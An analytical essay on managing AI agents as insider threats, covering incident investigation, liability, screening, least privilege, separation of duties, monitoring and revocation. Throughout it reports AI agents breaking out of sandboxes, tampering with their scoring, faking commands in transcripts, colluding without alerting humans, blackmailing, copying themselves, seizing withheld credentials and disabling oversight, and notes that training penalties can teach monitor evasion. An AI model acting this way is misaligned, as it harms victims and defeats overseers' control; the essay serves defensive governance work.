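METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations into the worst ones. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

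An investigation of this kind would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether copies colluded or deceived anyone. The investigators would also consider whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's remedy would remove it. They would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts, run the models themselves and search the training data, and ideally retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that the work could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The six-day outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion was much narrower.

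Access to training lets a developer test what causes a model to misbehave. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. Transcripts can show what a model was thinking, but changing its training and observing the effect gives better evidence about causes. The experiment doesn't prove that cheating in training led to the July breaches, and Anthropic doesn't claim that such cheating was the only cause.

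Investigators may eventually be able to learn more about a model's misconduct than about an employee's, because they can repeat a model's training with one part missing but can't do the same with a person's upbringing. They also have to examine the work of the people who train and test the model. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use. Suspending a model doesn't correct such mistakes or improve weak tests, so both can affect its successor. Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

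### Who can be deterred, and who should be liable

An employee may decide not to break a rule for fear of being fired, getting a bad reference or even going to prison. Nobody has shown that a model holds back because it expects a later penalty. Retraining can change a model's behaviour, but it is more like correcting a habit than threatening a punishment. Penalties during training can also teach a model to evade the monitor that catches it. Anthropic tried to reduce this risk when it adapted the monitor for its training environments.

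Companies and their managers do respond to penalties, so liability makes sense only if it falls on the people and organisations that develop, run or deploy the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. An employee has a manager, but it may be unclear who within a company is responsible for an AI agent. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Pez Nikpour of the consultancy Slalom says that businesses are expanding their use of agents without always deciding who owns them.

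Australia plans to put more of the responsibility on developers. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare breach. It intends to create an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that don't report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models' conduct, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027.

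OpenAI itself will probably escape punishment for the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that companies that report breaches promptly under the new rules should receive some protection from penalties. That protection would matter in a case like this one, because the authorities might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI had kept quiet.

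### The superior-skill rule

A "reasonable steps" test raises the question of whether more skill should mean more responsibility, which US negligence law answers for people. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, carefulness depends mainly on the likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. The first two resemble the terms of the expected-harm formula. Under Section 12, a court deciding whether someone acted with reasonable care should also consider any skill or knowledge they have beyond that of most people.

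Suppose a structural engineer and a shop assistant both see a crack in a balcony and let guests walk onto it. The shop assistant may have had no reason to worry, but the engineer was careless if they recognised the crack as a sign of imminent collapse. Greater knowledge raises the standard of care, but people with less skill than average generally still have to meet the ordinary standard.

The rule doesn't apply directly to an AI agent, because an AI agent is not a legal person and can't be negligent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. When a skilled human employee is careless at work, a court can consider the employee's skill and then hold the employer liable. A company using an AI agent has no negligent employee to answer for, so a court can consider the agent's skill only through what the company itself knew or should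 have known.

A developer usually knows a great deal about its model. If its own tests show that the model can break into corporate networks and sometimes ignores its instructions, section 12 supports holding the developer to a standard that reflects this knowledge. The ordinary test also supports more expensive precautions, because severe harm is easier to foresee when an agent is more skilled. Deployers' knowledge varies much more. A bank with its own AI testing team might have to meet a higher standard than a small shop that bought the same agent.

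Negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the company's position would have found out, as well as on what the company knew. A company that stays ignorant of its agent's faults by never testing it could therefore still be liable. A deployer that ignored the developer's published warnings would have a poor excuse.

The rule has limits in cases like those of 2026. Section 12 appears in the volume on physical and emotional harm, but the agents mostly took data and credentials, and US courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Australian courts apply their own law. A claim over the Medicare breach might hardly need the rule, because it takes no special expertise to see that someone should watch an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards, or that the owner of a broken website should hear about it within days.

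## Proposals to manage AI systems as insiders

A company that may be liable for what its AI agents do has good reason to control them before they cause harm. It already has rules for employees who hold the same passwords, and two proposals would extend such rules to AI. Martin and Mercer adapt the general methods of personnel security. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's insider-risk programmes to cover the AI models it uses for sensitive work.

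### Martin and Mercer's adaptation of personnel security

Martin and Mercer's definition of an insider, which is based on betrayal of trust, resembles an older British one. Until 2023, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), whose predecessor Martin once headed, defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. NPSA then widened the term to anyone who has or had authorised access, partly because its research indicated that unintentional acts also cause harm. The wider definition suits AI better because a company can apply it without deciding whether an agent can betray anyone.

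Martin and Mercer sort protective measures by when they apply. Pre-trust measures, such as background checks, come before an organisation gives someone access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring, come afterwards. Both depend on foundations such as governance and workplace culture.

They also expect AI insiders to be hard to find for reasons other than speed and knowledge. People may struggle to interpret the behaviour of something so unlike themselves. An AI that can write and run code could create hidden channels for moving data out of an organisation. Users may also come to over-trust a model that is nearly always right, and could then miss one very damaging lie.

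One of their few examples of an AI insider is a model that acted on an inside tip about a share and then hid its reason from its manager. They concede that one can explain such behaviour without assuming a human-like intention to deceive. The Hugging Face intrusion gives their prediction little support, because the agents left many signs, which OpenAI's staff misjudged.

### What "functionally indistinguishable" covers

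Pistillo and colleagues reduce insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access to something important, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not the damage is intentional. They argue that AI models now meet both conditions. The US Department of War has put models on classified networks, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have also done things that resemble recognised forms of insider harm:

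| What a model did or could do | Nearest category of insider harm |
|---|---|
| Secretly reported its user's conduct to outsiders | Unauthorised disclosure (a leak) |
| Blackmailed its developer or user | Unauthorised disclosure (a leak) |
| Tampered with a task or system | Sabotage, or a cyber threat |
| Tried to copy itself elsewhere | Unauthorised disclosure, a cyber threat or theft |
| Made a mistake with sensitive data | Accidental disclosure (a spill) |

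Pistillo and colleagues also mention models that secretly gained extra permissions, lied or tried to disable their oversight. These behaviours can make any of the harms in the table worse or harder to detect. They caution that a model that misbehaves in a test designed to provoke misconduct will not necessarily do so in use. They published the memorandum in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion provided a real case.

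The comparison covers the kinds of harm but not their size. A clerk who attaches a classified file to one email and an agent that attaches it to 400 emails have both caused a spill. The argument leaves out how fast the agent works, how many copies are running and how much more it knows than its supervisors. The memorandum therefore makes a good case for including AI models in insider-risk programmes, but it doesn't show whether controls designed for people would be strict enough.

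The suggestion that AI may currently pose the greater risk is based on the wording of existing policies, most of which refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover models. Rewriting the policies to cover models would not change the agents' speed or number.

Their three recommendations are to:

- test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, to find out both what it can do and what it tends to do with its access;
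- monitor it continuously once it is in use, and promptly report and block any misaligned action;
- keep strengthening the controls that prevent harm even when a model has evaded the testing and monitoring.

The last of these matters most for a very capable model, because it assumes that the overseers will sometimes lose.

### Capability, opportunity and motivation

According to *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, guidance from Britain's NPSA, a deliberate insider event requires capability (the ability to carry it out), opportunity (access and a reasonable expectation of success) and motivation (a reason to act). An organisation can lower its risk by reducing any of the three.

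*Risk assessment for personnel security* (2009), an earlier version from NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, divides the likelihood of an attack into intent, capability and opportunity. Capability includes skills, knowledge and resources, so on this model greater skill makes a deliberate attack more likely as well as more damaging. NPSA adds that the three factors affect each other, since a highly motivated person may seek new skills or create opportunities. An AI system's skill can itself create the opportunity, as when early versions of Mythos Preview extracted credentials that Anthropic had withheld.

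Employers have little control over their staff's capability, because they can't make an engineer forget how to break into a server. But a company can give a job to a weaker AI model. Sorting invoices doesn't require the hacking skills of the strongest models, and using a model without those skills reduces the risk even if its permissions stay the same.

Motivation is the hardest of the three to apply to AI. NPSA advises employers to watch for pressures such as money trouble, and for signs such as antagonism or social withdrawal. A model has no personal finances, and anything that functions as a motive probably comes from its training and instructions. OpenAI's agents, for instance, had earned rewards for cheating and were working on tasks they could not complete.

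In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) compared NPSA's model with a draft safety case for an AI coding agent at a fictional robotics company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Their draft covered capability and opportunity but contained little about motivation. Instead, it assumed that the agent was misaligned and relied on monitoring, other controls and the robot's design to limit the damage.

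Treating every AI agent as a possible saboteur is prudent when nobody can reliably measure a model's motives. An employer who openly treated every engineer this way would soon make them resentful, and NPSA warns that disaffection is common in insider cases. No similar effect is known in AI agents, although strict controls can still slow their work.

### Screening

Screening assumes that an applicant's past conduct is a guide to future conduct. Martin and Mercer accept that none of the usual checks applies directly to an AI system, but they suggest analogies. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, is a little like a CV. A model's training data might stand in for a person's associates, and the model's country of origin for the person's nationality. AI systems have no criminal records, but an organisation such as AISI could keep a register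 of their wrongdoing, and METR's collection of 44 incidents is a start.

Screening is seriously limited for people because most insiders turn bad after they join. In a study that NPSA cites, 76% of insider cases were self-initiated and only 6% involved deliberate infiltration. But a tendency that a model acquired in training is present before deployment, so a sufficiently good test could find it.

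A company could test an exact copy of a model on 10,000 realistic temptations over a weekend, which no employer could do with a job applicant. If the model broke no rules in 10,000 independent trials, the company could be 95% confident that its true rate of violations in such situations was below 0.03%. This is much stronger assurance than a reference from a former manager, but an agent with 20,000 similar tasks a year could still cause an average of up to six incidents annually.

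The calculation fails if the trials don't resemble the job or the model behaves better because it detects signs of a test. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared later in ordinary use. An agent can also change after it passes. Martin and Mercer mention upgrades with new training data, well-meaning developers who gradually alter a model's instructions, and attackers who insert their own.

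An organisation therefore has to clear a specific version of a model together with its instructions, tools and permissions. In the safety case that Barrett and colleagues drafted, an agent loses the right to add code to the product after any change to its model version, supporting software or permissions, and must pass new checks to regain it. Employers don't face quite the same problem with staff, because a cleared employee isn't replaced overnight by a similar person with the same access.

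### Least privilege

Least privilege works best when a person's job is well defined and stable. Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change roles, because nobody cancels the old ones. Martin and Mercer call this privilege creep and want developers and users of AI systems to guard against it.

An agent may book travel and later repair a database. The easiest way to cover both tasks is to let it use its owner's account, which gives it far more access than either needs. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," said Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

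Agents are better suited than people to very narrow permissions. John Sahlin of the technology contractor GDIT proposes replacing standing access with temporary, conditional permissions for each task, as reported in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*. An employee who had to request new permissions 50 times a day would get very little done, but software can issue and withdraw an agent's permissions in moments, as long as a person doesn't have to approve each one.

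National cyber agencies also favour tight limits. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks altogether. A summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), reports that the agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This guidance is stricter about agents' access than the equal-controls position would be, since few organisations could apply the same rule to human administrators, whose job is to run critical systems.

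Standards for carrying out this advice are less advanced. In February 2026, a centre within NIST published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. David Soto, security chief at the vendor Trellix, said the US government's efforts were "barely starting" in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

Least privilege also depends on insiders being unable to use any permissions beyond the ones listed. The PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had meant to give it, and a more skilled agent may find several. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI* recommends segmentation, or blocking connections between parts of a network unless a particular job needs them. An agent that steals a password for the payroll system can then do little with it if the agent's computer can't connect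 to that system.

### Separation of duties and shared mistakes

A company that requires two people to approve a large payment relies on their independence. They are unlikely to overlook the same error, and a dishonest one would have to risk asking the other to go along. If an AI system's action needs a second approval, using another AI model instead of a person would be cheap, but the check would be weaker the more often the two models make the same mistake.

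Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure this. Simply counting agreements is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

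CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers calculate observed agreement on a multiple-choice question by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding the products. They then average over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means that they agree completely. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

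Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the faults in a company's code. By chance, they would agree on 68% of the faults (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their CAPA is 0.5, they actually agree on 84% and disagree on 16%. Each reviewer misses half of that 16%, or 8% of all faults, while the other catches them. Since each misses 20% in total, both miss the remaining 12%.

| CAPA between the reviewers | Faults that both miss |
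|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

With a CAPA of 1, the second reviewer catches no faults that the first one missed. With a CAPA of 0.5, three times as many faults get through as the company would expect if the reviewers were independent.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two large sets of questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

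In a related experiment, nine models marked written answers from other models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This was partly because better models also resembled the judges more, but the preference remained after the researchers took accuracy into account. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

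If models from different companies share mistakes, two copies with the same training almost certainly share more, though Goel and colleagues did not test two copies of one model. A second copy may still catch an occasional slip, but it is much less likely to catch an error the model makes consistently, just as people who proofread their own work miss the words they don't know how to spell.

Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other, which should work better than using copies of one model. This advantage will shrink as models improve if the trend Goel and colleagues found continues. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, so it can't show how often today's agents would miss the same fault in a large program.

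Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. Colleagues often share the same training, and Goel et al. note that human interviewers also prefer candidates who resemble them. Still, a person and a model probably share fewer blind spots than two copies of the model do, provided the person actually reads the work.

Separation of duties is also supposed to prevent collusion, but it does this less well when the agents are copies. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human. MeriTalk reports that Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, a security vendor, suggests dividing a workflow among several agents and giving each only the permissions for its own part. This prevents any one agent from completing a dangerous operation alone. But if the agents are copies, a malicious instruction that gets one to request a payment may also get another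 to approve it.

### Monitoring

Martin and Mercer would adapt to AI three methods that employers use to monitor staff: confidential channels for colleagues to report concerns, software that flags departures from a user's normal behaviour, and software that detects sensitive data leaving the organisation. They acknowledge that it is hard to know which early warning signs to look for in a model. A salesperson who starts downloading engineering files at midnight stands out, but a general-purpose agent may have a legitimate reason to do almost anything at any hour.

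However, a company can monitor an agent far more completely than an employee. It can record every command and often the agent's written reasoning, whereas it can't record an employee's thoughts. It can also search the record for a pattern discovered later, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The company needs to protect the record from the agent, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked commands in their transcripts.

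A US defence security agency found that 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing, according to FedScoop. When an agent works through an employee's account, the log may not show which of them issued a command. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity and keeping an audit trail of its activities.

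US officials disagree about how closely people should supervise AI agents. At the October event where Rojas spoke, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be "in the loop". Rojas doubted that agencies had enough people to do this at every step after staff cuts, and preferred to let agents work within restricted permissions under continuous automated monitoring. Approval fatigue could make Phogat's approach less cautious than it appears, because people who must approve many actions may stop checking them carefully.

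### Deterrence

Deterrence assumes that the insider fears being caught, and nobody has shown that a model does. Martin and Mercer propose that organisations deter outsiders instead, by persuading hostile states and criminals that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public. That might discourage some attackers, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which had no outside accomplice.

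The absence of deterrence makes monitoring less valuable. Suppose a company raises its chance of catching an incident in time from 60% to 90%. The share it misses falls from 40% to 10%, so missed incidents fall to a quarter. If employees know about the change and half of the would-be offenders are deterred, missed incidents fall to an eighth. With AI agents, the company gets only the reduction from better detection, unless the developer uses what the monitoring finds to improve the model's training.

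### Revocation

When a company suspends an employee, it disables their accounts and collects their badge. Managers hesitate to do this because the employee still remembers what they learned and may have a grievance, and because a wrongly accused employee has been harmed. An AI agent can stop in the middle of a task, wait a week and resume without resentment, so a false alarm usually results only in lost work. A company can therefore justify suspending an agent on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a person.

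This advantage depends on preparation. Pillai lists three common security gaps: agents lack individual identities, visibility is poor, and a compromised agent can't be disabled quickly (MeriTalk). He has a commercial interest in the problem, because his company is developing a switch that would automatically isolate an agent when its behaviour departs from normal. He accepts that organisations may want a person to decide whether to isolate an agent in critical systems, where a false alarm could shut down something essential.

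Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US government define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and specify how to contain the model, revoke its permissions and carry out a formal review. Such a rule could have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when its on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. If the company had already decided that unauthorised scanning of its network always meant suspension, nobody would have had to judge how serious the scanning looked.

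In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published guidance listing ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which AI agents go rogue (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Parnes (2026) objects in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Revocation is of limited help to victims. The Australian agency whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent entered could take its own website offline, but it could not switch off the agent.
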